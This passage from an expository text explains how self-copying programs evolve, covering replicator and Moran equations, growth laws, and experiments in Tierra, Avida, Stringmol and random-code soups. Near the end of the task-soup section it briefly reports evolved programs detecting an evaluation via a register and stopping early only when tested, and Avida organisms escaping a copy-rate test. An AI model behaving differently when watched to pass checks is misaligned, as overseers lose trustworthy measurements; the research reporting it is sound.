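The total, N, stays constant only if deletions balance new copies, which means that φN equals the sum of f_j n_j over all the variants. Dividing by N, and writing x_i for the share n_i/N, gives the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − φ), where φ = Σ f_j x_j.

The bracket is multiplied by x_i because only existing programs make copies, so a variant that is absent stays absent. Inside the bracket, f_i is the gain from copying and φ is the loss from deletion, which equals the average fitness of the population. A variant therefore gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when it is below. The average rises as fitter variants spread, so a variant that is gaining share now may lose it later.

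Shares follow the same equation when the population has no limit. If every n_i grows freely, the rate of change of n_i/N is still f_i x_i minus x_i Σ f_j x_j. The only difference is that φ is now the growth rate of the whole population instead of the rate of deletion. This is the general reason the 75 days didn't depend on scarcity.

For two variants the equation reduces to dx/dt = (f_1 − f_2) x (1 − x). In the example the fitnesses are ln(2)/9 and ln(2)/10, which differ by about 0.0077 per hour. The product x(1 − x) is tiny when either variant is rare and largest when they are equally common, so x barely changes for a long time and then changes rapidly around the 75th day.

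If the fitnesses are constant, the average fitness itself changes at the rate

dφ/dt = Σ x_i (f_i − φ)²,

which is the variance in fitness. So the average never falls, and it stops rising when all the remaining programs are equally fit. The equation leaves out both errors and chance, and whether the fitnesses really are constant depends on how the programs copy themselves.

### Three growth laws

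The derivation assumed that each program copies itself at a rate that has nothing to do with how many others of its kind there are. More generally, a variant might grow according to

dn/dt = k n^p,

where k measures its efficiency. Each program then makes k n^(p−1) copies per unit of time. This is constant if p is 1, falls as the variant becomes more common if p is less than 1, and rises if p is more than 1.

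Interest in the other values of p came from chemistry. As von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) recount in *The monetary growth order*, the first artificial self-replicating molecule, in 1986, was a six-base piece of DNA that helped to assemble copies of itself from two three-base pieces. Its growth rate was proportional to the square root of its concentration, because strands stick together in pairs and a paired strand can't serve as a template. If S free strands pair up at a rate aS² and P pairs separate at a rate bP, the two processes balance when S = √(bP/a). When most strands are in pairs, the number of free templates therefore grows as the square root of the total number of strands.

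Eörs Szathmáry, building on earlier work by Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, asked what each growth law implies for selection. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, give the equation for a population of fixed size:

dx_i/dt = k_i x_i^p − x_i φ, where φ = Σ k_j x_j^p.

With p = 1 this is the replicator equation with constant fitness. If a few copies of a more efficient variant enter a population of the less efficient one, their share δ grows as dδ/dt = (k_1 − k_2)δ, so the more efficient variant always increases and takes over, whatever the starting numbers. A program that copies itself into free memory without interfering with other copies should follow this law.

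With p = 1/2 both variants survive. Their shares stop changing when k_1/√x_1 = k_2/√x_2, that is, when

x_1/x_2 = (k_1/k_2)².

If the efficiencies are in the ratio 10 to 9, the population settles at about 55 per cent to 45. Even a variant with a tenth of its rival's efficiency remains at about one per cent. The ratio tends to the same value with unlimited room, where each variant grows as (√n_0 + kt/2)² from a starting number n_0, so scarcity isn't responsible for the coexistence. A digital counterpart might be a program whose copies lock each other's files when they meet, so that neither can copy itself until one releases its lock. If no program copies itself and a server produces each variant from a master file at a steady rate, p is 0 and the variants coexist in proportion to those rates.

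With p = 2, starting numbers matter as much as efficiency, because the variant with the larger initial product k_i x_i takes over. A variant with a 10-to-9 advantage in efficiency wins only if it starts with more than 9/19 of the population, or about 47 per cent. One that starts at one in a million loses even if it is a thousand times as efficient, since its product is only about a thousandth of its rival's. It would also lose without a limit on growth. Each variant's numbers would then follow n_0/(1 − k n_0 t), which becomes infinite at time 1/(k n_0), so the variant with the larger k n_0 would get there first.

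Programs that need a partner of their own kind to copy themselves might follow this law. In Tierra, an early system of digital organisms, some programs that evolved alongside parasites could copy themselves only next to a program like themselves. Once they filled the memory, though, nearly all of them would have had such a neighbour, and p would have been closer to 1. File formats might also follow the law, if people adopt a format because those they exchange files with already use it. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry compare p = 2 with the economist Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns, in which being common is an advantage.

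### What the exponent leaves out

The copying mechanism alone doesn't always determine the growth law. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule on a grid, each of which needed the other to copy itself. This mechanism might be expected to give p = 2, and with slow copying it roughly did. With fast copying, the molecules formed a single dense cluster and could copy themselves only at its edge. On a flat grid the edge grows as the square root of the number of molecules inside, so the total grew as the square of time, which corresponds to p = 1/2. Growth was exponential only when one kind of molecule was much slower than the other both to copy itself and to decay.

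Digital organisms that can write only into neighbouring cells should also follow the square-root law while they spread from one cluster. Once the grid is full, the clusters touch, and a faster variant can overwrite its slower neighbours along the border until none remain, so the early growth pattern does not guarantee that fast and slow variants will coexist.

A paper that counts Szathmáry among its authors has now corrected the theory on just this point. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, object that under the square-root law a strand's rate of copying rises without limit as its type becomes rare, so that no type can ever die out. They modelled the pairing of strands directly. A rare type has hardly any partners to pair with, and it simply grows exponentially at the rate

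λ = ( −(b + cr) + √((b + cr)² + 4bcr) ) / 2,

where b is the rate at which pairs separate, c the rate of copying and r the concentration of raw material. A newcomer can establish itself only if its λ is greater than the rate at which the existing community is replacing itself. In a model community of ten types, with values of λ between 1.24 and 2.59, lowering the total concentration eliminated the types one by one, starting with the lowest λ.

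This matters most when exponential types compete with sub-exponential ones (p below 1). *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) used the simple law and concluded that a sub-exponential type can drive out an exponential one, while the reverse is impossible in principle. That follows if there is no limit on how fast a rare sub-exponential type can grow. With a limit, the reverse is possible, and in the model by Kovács and colleagues an exponential type eliminates every type with a lower λ. If the total concentration is then allowed to rise, the exponential type takes up all of the increase. The corrected model describes programs better, because even the rarest program can't copy itself faster than its processor allows.

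The ceiling also matters for the error threshold. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, found that under the square-root law a favoured type in an infinite population persists at any error rate below one that spoils every copy. This is probably the same artefact, because errors can't eliminate a type whose growth rate rises without limit as it becomes rarer. In their simulations of finite populations, which tracked individual strands ten bases long, errors reduced variety. On average, 65 per cent of the original types survived at an error rate of 0.01 per base, and 16 per cent at 0.15.

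The exponent alone doesn't show whether types can coexist. Each type must also limit its own growth more than it limits the growth of others. Kovács and colleagues point out that if strands paired with other types as readily as with their own, only the combined total would grow sub-exponentially, and the faster type would still win. The crowded grid doesn't allow coexistence because an occupied cell blocks every variant equally.

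### When competition preserves variety

Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness changes with how common it is. The replicator equation still applies, but each f_i depends on the variants' shares of the population. The growth laws with p other than 1 are special cases of this kind of selection. When fitness falls as a variant spreads, rare variants have an advantage, and competition can maintain variety instead of removing it.

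Separate resources are the most familiar way for this to happen. For example, a full store of N programs might have two pools of processor time. One supplies 700 units an hour to programs that add numbers, the other supplies 300 to programs that sort lists, and each copy uses one unit. If adders make up a share x of the population, each adder makes 700/(xN) copies an hour and each sorter makes 300/((1 − x)N). The two rates are equal at x = 0.7. If adders rise to 90 per cent, each sorter makes almost four times as many copies as each adder, and the shares return to 70 and 30 per cent.

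No resource is plentiful here, because the programs use all the processor time and constantly overwrite each other. A faster adder that needed only 0.9 units of processor time to copy itself would eliminate the other adders, which compete with it for the same resource, but would reduce the sorters' share only from 30 to about 28 per cent.

The outcome of competition depends on what is scarce. In many experiments with Avida, places in the population are limited but the rewards for calculations are not. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* describes such a set-up, in which a program's fitness doesn't depend on what the others do. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes another, with 400 programs in effectively a single niche. Experimenters can instead give each calculation its own resource pool, which the programs deplete as they use it.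 *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) uses four such pools so that specialists can coexist. In one version, each pool is refilled at 100 units per time step.

Chow, Wilke and colleagues tested the effects of depletable resources in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004). They kept each population at 3,000 programs, with every newborn replacing a random program. Each population started from an ancestor that could copy itself but couldn't do any of nine rewarded calculations, each of which had its own resource. All nine resources flowed in at the same rate within an experiment, and they varied that rate over six orders of magnitude between experiments. The populations had no spatial structure, so variants couldn't survive simply by keeping apart.

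At intermediate rates the programs split into as many as six lasting species, which Chow and colleagues define as clusters of closely related programs. In one population one species lived on a single resource while another used five, and each used more of at least one resource than any other species did. When the researchers tested whether a species could recover from being rare, it did, and the whole community soon returned to a stable balance. This is good evidence that the advantage of rarity, and not just slow replacement, let the species coexist. The balance was not permanent, since a new species occasionally drove out two old ones.

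At the highest rates of resource supply, a single species took over. Places in the population were still limited, and with abundant resources the programs competed only on how fast they could copy themselves. The winners did only the simplest calculations, because these gave them all the energy they needed. Variety also fell at the lowest rates, where the calculations used more energy than they brought in and programs lived on the small basic allowance that all of them received.

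The result at low supply may be specific to Avida. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2013) found in simulations of a different system that specialists persisted when resources were scarce and generalists took over when they were abundant. It attributes the difference to Avida's basic allowance, which lets programs reproduce slowly without any resources, so the population drifts instead of specialising.

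The number of exponentially growing types that can coexist in a steady state is also limited to the number of factors that both limit their growth and change with their numbers. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (2017) applies this to molecules built from four nucleotides, where at most four complementary pairs of strands can coexist if nothing else regulates them. The six species that Chow and colleagues found on nine resources are within the limit.

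### Chance

In a finite population, the better copier often loses even when the earlier equations favour it, because random deletions can remove it while it has only a few copies. Patrick Moran proposed the simplest model of this in 1958. At each step, one of N programs copies itself, and the copy overwrites a program picked at random. A program's chance of being the one that copies itself is proportional to its fitness.

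Suppose i programs belong to a new variant with fitness r, and the other N − i have fitness 1. The new variant gains a program when it makes the copy and the copy overwrites one of the others, which has the probability

ri/(ri + N − i) × (N − i)/N.

It loses one with the probability

(N − i)/(ri + N − i) × i/N.

The gain is r times as likely as the loss, whatever i is. Now let h_i be the chance that the variant eventually takes over from i copies. Because the odds are always r to 1, each extra copy adds 1/r times as much to this chance as the copy before it did. The additions h_1, h_1/r, h_1/r² and so on, N of them in all, must sum to 1, since a variant with all N places has already taken over. Summing the series gives the fixation probability, the chance that a single copy takes over:

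h_1 = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

For a neutral variant, with r = 1, all the additions are equal and the chance is 1/N.

A one per cent advantage, r = 1.01, gives these results:

| Population | Better variant (r = 1.01) | Neutral variant | Worse variant (r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 50 | about 2.5% | 2% | about 1.5% |
| N = 1,000 | about 1% | 0.1% | about 0.00004% |

In the small population, the outcome depends mostly on chance. The better variant is only slightly more likely to take over than a neutral one, and a harmful variant has a fair chance of taking over. In the large population, the better variant is ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and harmful variants almost never do. As a rough guide, selection dominates when N(r − 1) is well above 1, and drift does when it is well below. Here the product is 0.5 in the small population and 10 in the large one.

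Even in the large population, about 99 per cent of such improvements disappear, so the same improvement would have to arise about 70 times to have an even chance of taking over at least once. A steady supply of new variants therefore matters even if a better program has already appeared in the store, since that program may have been lost.

In the example of the two doubling times, r is 10/9. If the store holds a million programs and only one belongs to the faster variant, the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent. With 50 copies it is over 99 per cent. When a single copy's lineage does survive, it typically draws level with the slower variant around day 65 instead of day 75, because surviving lineages mostly had a lucky start. In unlimited memory with no deletions, the single copy could never have been lost. Limited memory therefore removes slow variants in the long run, but it can also eliminate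 new fast ones by chance.

Chance can also undo coexistence. Paczkó and colleagues started with ten types of strand that grew roughly according to the square-root law, and counted a type as surviving if it kept at least a thousandth of the population. With 1,000 strands, on average 44 per cent of the types survived when the fastest copied itself 2.8 times as fast as the slowest, and 26 per cent when it was 19 times as fast. With 100,000 strands, the figures were 87 and 60 per cent. Some of these losses would be expected even without chance, because under the exact square-root law the slowest of ten types with the 19-fold spread would have a share of about 0.00075, which is below the cutoff for survival.

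Pairing between different types seems to have caused much of the remaining loss. When the researchers prevented it and balanced the chemical composition of the strands, all ten types survived in a population of 10,000, even when their speeds varied tenfold. In a separate model with an inflow of raw material, only one type survived when material was severely scarce, speeds differed widely and pairs decayed rapidly.

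### The argument restated

These corrections give the following argument.

1. Programs copy themselves, and they differ in ways that affect their fitness.
2. Copies inherit these differences, without errors or biased inheritance cancelling the advantage of the fitter variants.
3. Therefore a variant whose fitness is above the average, given the present make-up of the population, can be expected to gain share.
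4. There isn't room for every copy, and the variants depend on the same limited resources.
5. The fitter variant keeps its advantage as it spreads, and it isn't lost by chance while it is rare.
6. Therefore it tends to replace the others.

Copying errors don't appear in the first step because the differences may already exist. Errors supply new differences, but they aren't necessary, since deliberate changes can supply them too.

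Only step 6 requires scarcity, at least among variants that would otherwise all keep growing. It also requires the variants to compete for the same resources. If they depend on separate resources, scarcity can instead hold them in a stable balance.

Which variants count as the "variants that copy themselves better" in the original argument can depend on how common each one is. With p = 2, a variant that would be the best copier if it were common can be the worst while it is rare, and it will disappear. With separate resources, a variant can be the best copier only until it becomes common. In every case, selection requires heritable differences in fitness, with fitness measured in the current population.

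## What evolves when programs copy themselves and no goal is set

When fitness is implicit, a program's success depends heavily on the other programs around it. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs evolved to exploit one another and to resist being exploited.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats its memory as space and its processor time as energy, and self-copying programs compete for both. He avoided the machine code of real computers for two main reasons. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate. Real machine code is also brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks a program.

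Ray made Tierra's code less brittle in two ways. It has only 32 instructions, whereas a processor with 32-bit instructions has about four billion, counting every bit pattern that random changes could produce. Programs also jump to patterns instead of numbered addresses. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest place in memory that holds the complementary pattern, 1110, which may be inside another program.

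A run starts with a single 80-instruction program, which Ray wrote by hand and calls the ancestor, in a memory that holds about 60,000 instructions.

1. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory of that length.
2. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then divides, which gives the copy a simulated processor of its own. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.
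3. The system gives every program a short turn of processor time, over and over.
4. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it makes an execution error, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty programs.
5. Random errors flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed.

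Only the owner of a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read the code there and run it. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the ancestor's roughly 375 descendants fill the memory.

Although Ray doesn't score the programs, his rule for dividing processor time affects their fitness. If every program gets the same amount of time per turn, short programs finish copying themselves sooner and leave more copies. If the time is proportional to program length, this advantage disappears, and if it grows faster than length, long programs have the advantage. When the rule favoured short programs, they shrank a great deal. The shortest program that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

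### Parasites and resistant hosts

Some programs became even more successful by losing their copying code. The ancestor marks this code with the pattern 1100 and its end with the pattern 1110. A single error in instruction 42 changes 1100 to 1110. A program with this error calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so it copies only the first 45, and its offspring has no copying code.

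The offspring can still find its own beginning and end, and it can still request memory. When it calls the missing code, the system searches the surrounding memory and may find the right pattern in a neighbour. The short program then uses the neighbour's code to copy itself. Ray calls such programs parasites, and they usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

This kind of parasite doesn't damage its host but competes with it for memory and processor time. Where the rules favour short programs, the parasite copies itself faster than the host. If hosts become scarce, however, its attempts to use their copying code fail, the errors move it up the reaper's queue, and it soon disappears. When Ray ran the ancestor with the 45-instruction parasite and mutation turned off, their numbers rose and fell in cycles. The parasite's fitness is zero when it is alone and high when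 it is surrounded by ancestors, so no single number describes how well it copies itself.

Resistant hosts then evolved. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs from a resistant 79-instruction variant, the parasite copied itself a few times and was then eliminated. A later parasite of 51 instructions could coexist with this host despite its resistance. Ray tested 14 other parasites of that length, and none could coexist with it.

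In some hosts, the copying code didn't return control to the parasite that had called it. The parasite's processor instead continued into code that replaced the parasite's stored position and length with the host's, so from then on it copied the host. These hosts, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, drove the parasites to extinction.

After the parasites disappeared, the population became fairly uniform. The 61-instruction programs that took over could copy themselves only next to similar programs, because each relied on a pattern at the end of its neighbour to send its processor back to its own beginning. Programs of 27 instructions then spread by sitting between these neighbours and taking control of the processor as it passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

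Parasites may also preserve variety. Ray started a population with hosts of 20 lengths, and after 30 million instructions only 8 lengths were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting population, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own. This is a single comparison, but it fits the general rule that competition preserves variety when common types suffer more than rare ones.

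### Whether short parasites take over

In Tierra, the hosts can usually copy themselves even when parasites are present. Parasites should be more dangerous in a system where programs copy only each other. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied such a system, Stringmol, in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*. Stringmol programs are strings of instructions. When two strings meet and bind, one can copy the other, one instruction at a time. A parasite is a string that others can copy but that can't copy them.

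A parasite can be short because it needs little more than the part that lets it bind, and short strings take less time to copy. Parasites should therefore replace the strings that do the copying, after which no string can be copied and the population dies out. This tended to happen in earlier Stringmol experiments, where any string could meet any other.

In the 2021 experiments, strings lived on a grid and could bind only to their neighbours. The population died out in 12 of 20 runs and was still alive after two million time steps in the other eight. In these runs, replicators spread into empty cells while parasites multiplied behind them, so parasites could destroy one group without reaching all the others.

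The surviving replicators also became better at resisting parasites. One change made them slower. Before copying its partner, a replicator overwrote itself with its own code, which left it unchanged but took time. This can help because a fixed delay reduces the advantage of being short. If copying takes 100 steps for a replicator and 50 for a parasite, the parasite is twice as fast. If every copy requires an extra 100 steps, the times become 200 and 150, and the parasite is only a third faster.

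The sample timings in the paper don't show this effect directly. The original replicator took 230 steps to copy its own kind and 188 to copy a parasite, while a later replicator with the delay took 183 and 129, a larger gap in relative terms. The strings in the two examples had different lengths, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the explanation. The better evidence is that such a delay evolved in every run Hickinbotham and colleagues analysed.

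In the run described in most detail, replicators later began to check their partners. A replicator passed control to the other string, and copied it only if that string had the code to pass control back. Short parasites lacked this code, but new parasites soon appeared that had it, because they descended from the replicators and had lost only part of the replicators' code. The replicators then evolved further checks, and after 1.5 million time steps only 323 of 5,671 reactions, or about 6 per cent, were parasitic.

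With parasites so rare, the checks no longer gave much advantage, so replicators became shorter and simpler, and parasites returned. The expected takeover happened in most runs, but where space protected some of the replicators, selection favoured defences that made copying slower and more complicated. A prediction based on copying speed alone would have been wrong here, as it would have been for the slow Avida programs that beat faster ones at high error rates.

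### Private memory in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Tierra directly inspired Avida, but each Avida program has its own memory and simulated processor, rather than the shared memory that Tierra's parasites relied on. Avida programs affect each other mainly by taking up space and, in some experiments, by using up resources.

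Each program occupies one cell of a grid whose opposite edges join. To reproduce, it requests memory, copies its instructions one by one and divides. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system then places the offspring in one of nine cells, the parent's own or one of the eight around it. If any of these is empty, the offspring goes there. Otherwise the system picks one of the nine at random and deletes the program in it, which may be the parent. Unlike Tierra's reaper, this rule does not depend on a program's age or errors. Experimenters can also let offspring land anywhere on the grid, which removes the effect of distance.

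In each round, programs get enough processor time to execute an average of 30 instructions each. If all receive equal shares, a program that needs fewer executed instructions to copy itself leaves more offspring. C G and colleagues set the error rates at 0.0075 substitutions per copied instruction, and 0.05 insertions and 0.05 deletions per division. At that substitution rate, a program of eight instructions would have about 0.06 substitutions per copy, and one of a hundred would have 0.75.

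*Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* distinguishes Avida's intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, from the external fitness landscape that researchers can add by giving programs extra processor time for performing calculations. Without these rewards, fitness is implicit, although the experimenter still sets the rules for how programs share space and time. These fixed rules make experiments easier to repeat and interpret, but they give programs fewer ways to affect one another than Tierra does.

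### Starting without a designed ancestor

Most experiments with Tierra and Avida start from an ancestor that a person wrote. Avida's designers assumed that self-copying programs were too rare to find by chance. One of their standard ancestors has 15 instructions, each chosen from a set of 26, so there are about 1.7 × 10^21 programs of that length. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find any particular one.

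However, many different programs may be able to copy themselves. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths. They counted a program as a self-replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. They found 6 with eight instructions, 58 with fifteen and 106 with thirty. At fifteen instructions, this is about one program in 17 million, so there should be roughly 10^14 replicators of that length.

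LaBar and colleagues then tested whether these self-copying programs could evolve further. From each program, they ran ten populations of 3,600 programs for 1,000 generations, rewarding only faster copying. Most of the programs more than doubled their fitness. LaBar and colleagues call the roughly 3 per cent that did not "evolutionarily sterile", although a program that improves by less than a factor of two has still evolved.

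In a longer test that did reward calculations, each of the 58 fifteen-instruction programs evolved at least one new ability in at least one of its ten populations. The hand-written ancestor did so in only one of its ten. Random replicators can therefore be better starting points than designed ones, perhaps because nobody chose the hand-written ancestor for its ability to evolve.

C G and colleagues later tested every possible program of seven or eight instructions. None of the 8 billion with seven instructions could copy themselves, but 914 of the 209 billion with eight could, or about one in 228 million. Nearly all of these evolved higher fitness. The replicators fell into two families with different instruction sequences, and only one family evolved the ability to do new calculations. What a population can become may therefore depend on which replicator starts it.

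These searches establish how common replicators are in one programming language. They don't show selection starting by itself, because the researchers tested the programs one at a time and then moved the successful ones into populations.

### Replicators in a soup of random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) let the programs run on each other from the start. They filled a simulated soup with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, each treated as code in an extension of Brainfuck, a very small programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands. These commands move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or form loops.

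In each round, the system picks random pairs of strings, joins each pair into a 128-byte program, runs it for a limited time and splits it back into two strings. Because code and data share the same memory, a program can change either string. The system never adds or removes strings; a string copies itself by overwriting its partner.

In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were roughly as common without random mutation, and occurred in about half the runs when the pairings also followed a fixed sequence. When runs lasted only 128 rounds, 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, so replicators were rarely present at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares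 the result to Barricelli's self-copying numbers, which also formed larger self-copying structures that nobody had designed.

The conclusion about self-modification depended on an indirect measurement. The researchers detected replicators by compressing the whole soup, which becomes much easier when it is full of similar strings. This method can't detect a replicator that is lost before it spreads, which is common. When the researchers put one working replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. Half the time it was the second string in its pair, where the first string's code could overwrite it.

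Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, who include two authors of the earlier paper, tested individual programs for self-copying instead. They ran each program against random partners and checked whether its copies still worked after several generations. This allowed them to compare the soup with random sampling:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
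|---|---|
| Programs running on each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps by making it easier for the two pointers to start at matching positions in the two strings. Random sampling also replaces every byte at once, which the soup doesn't do, so Knierim and colleagues tried changing each byte with a probability of 1 in 200 per step. With the best mix of bytes, they still needed only 1.9 million programs.

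This undermines the earlier explanation, since random changes can find replicators at least as quickly as interaction between programs. But they do so only with a suitable mix of bytes. When all bytes were equally likely, interaction was about six times as fast as sampling. Choosing a suitable mix didn't require much knowledge, because making half the bytes commands, on average, was enough.

Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a replicator can spread only by overwriting other strings. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that combined previously copied pieces into longer ones beyond a certain limit. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Random change can therefore produce a replicator without starting selection.

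Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write had 60 bytes, and none arose by chance. None arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either, even after billions of executions, though a hand-written replicator usually took over when they added one. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is important but isn't the only factor.

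### Adding a task to the soup

In a soup without tasks, a program can succeed just by copying itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks so that programs could benefit from doing more. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in machine code for the Z80 processor, among 32 grids. The task on each grid was to evaluate a different polynomial.

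In each round, the system tests a program on three inputs. If the program gets all three right, its probability of interacting rises from 0.3 to 1, minus a penalty for taking a long time. An interaction copies the program only if its own code overwrites its partner, and a program that solves the task but can't copy itself eventually disappears. Fitness is therefore partly imposed by the task and partly implicit in the copying.

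The earliest successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, with a separate pair of instructions for each step. This took up all 32 of their bytes, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Copying this way took only a few bytes, which left room for code that solves polynomials, and the number of solved tasks rose.

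The compact replicators also took over in runs without tasks, because random errors were less likely to break them, but more slowly. Cicala and colleagues then removed the block-copying instructions. Replicators with a loop that copied one byte at a time took over instead, but consistently only in runs with tasks. Without tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

In a minority of runs, the penalty for running time had an unplanned effect: programs evolved to stop early during the test but keep running during interactions. They detected the test by checking a register that normally held a non-zero number only then. Some organisms in Avida once escaped a test of their copying rate in a similar way.

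### Whether novelty continues without a goal

Ray claimed that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", and repeated the claim in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995). He argued that a designer who fixes the criteria in advance prevents organisms from creating new ways to succeed. Organisms that evolve freely can exploit each other, which changes what counts as success for all of them.

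Tierra's parasites are good evidence for part of this claim. An experimenter who scored each program by how fast it copied itself with no other programs present would have given the 45-instruction parasite a zero. The experiment would then have lost the parasite, the hosts that resisted it and the hosts that captured its processor. A run of 15 billion instructions also produced a program that copied three instructions in each pass through its loop, which reduced the cycles needed to copy each instruction from ten to six. Programmers use the same technique, called unrolling the loop, but Ray hadn't put it into the ancestor.

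But the evidence is weaker for the part of the claim about what natural selection keeps producing. Where Tierra's rules favoured short programs, the programs in each run shrank to a limit and stayed there, even if Ray let the run continue much longer. The limit was 22 instructions in some runs, but others got stuck at 27 or 30 even though a shorter replicator was possible.

In another set of runs, the longest lasting 2.86 billion instructions, Ray's rules favoured neither short nor long programs. The population stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then shifted within one or two million instructions to programs about 400 to 800 instructions long. Programs of different lengths within that range kept replacing each other, but Ray never saw a population move substantially beyond it. In one run with rules that favoured long programs, they grew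 to more than 23,000 instructions. This shows that length can keep increasing, but longer programs don't necessarily have new abilities.

Other systems have similar limits. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran code for the Intel 8080 processor in one long memory, the replicators always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated, and none with a loop appeared. Stringmol changed for longer because new parasites kept arising, but its replicators lost many of their defences when parasites became rare. Competition with other programs can delay a standstill but doesn't guarantee lasting progress.

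The two kinds of selection are also hard to separate as sharply as Ray did. Hickinbotham and colleagues include Tierra among systems that use explicit fitness functions, in its case to keep the population alive. Most of the fitness of Tierra's programs is implicit because they copy themselves, but Ray made errors bring a program closer to deletion and decided whether short programs would have an advantage.

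Cicala and colleagues tested most directly whether programs benefit from controlling their own copying. In a second version of their system, an interaction replaced one program with an exact copy of the other. This version solved more of the harder polynomials because programs could use all 32 bytes for the task and never lost a solution through faulty copying. In the original version, where programs evolved their own copying code, solutions to a given polynomial descended from a wider range of earlier tasks at every mutation rate they tried. Both versions used tasks that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment can't show whether evolution without any task is more creative.

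Their other results do show how a designer's goal can block progress. Populations that were each given one polynomial to solve together solved at most 15 of the 32, all of them among the simplest, although each population had 32 times as many programs as a single grid in the main experiment. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. With 32 grids and 5 per cent of pairings drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy polynomials spread to other grids and became starting points for harder ones. Without this mixing, the grids solved only linear polynomials, and with 50 per cent mixing they did worse than with 5 per cent.

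Selection for a single fixed goal can miss useful intermediate steps and eliminate programs whose success depends on others, but a designer can avoid some of this by setting several goals and letting solutions move between them. Evolution without a goal has produced strategies that its designers didn't plan, but it has also stalled for long periods. Some of the stalling may be due to the small size of these systems. Cicala and colleagues attribute part of the ceiling on complexity in their experiments to the 32-byte limit on program length, although with 64 grids some programs of that length evolved to calculate sixth-degree polynomials.

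## How a fitness function decides which traits spread

In Tierra, a program's success depended on its neighbours and on a few rules that Ray had set. A designer who imposes a fitness function has more control, because they decide what to score, how many copies each score earns, and whether to score single programs or groups. Each of these decisions can change which traits spread.

### One round of selection

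Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe how imposed selection works with robots. In one experiment, two-wheeled robots had to drive round a looping maze without hitting the walls. Each robot had eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other, and a small neural network that turned the sensor readings into wheel speeds. A string of bits, the genome, set the strengths of the network's connections. Three separate populations of 80 robots went through this cycle:

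1. The experimenters fill the first generation with random genomes, which make the robots move at random.
2. They run each robot and score how efficiently it moves through the maze.
3. They choose the genomes with the highest scores as parents.
4. They pair the parents, swap parts of their genomes and make a few random changes.
5. The new genomes replace the old ones, and the cycle returns to the second step.

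In under 100 generations, most of the robots could drive round the maze without collisions. The score affects the genomes only through the choice of parents. It doesn't indicate which connection to strengthen, and it can't favour either of two genomes that produce equally good driving.

### Three ways to choose parents

Engineers often call the score itself the fitness function, but a score affects which traits spread only when a rule uses it to set how many copies each program gets. Suppose five programs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, an average of 4, and the next generation will also have five programs. There are three common ways to choose the parents.

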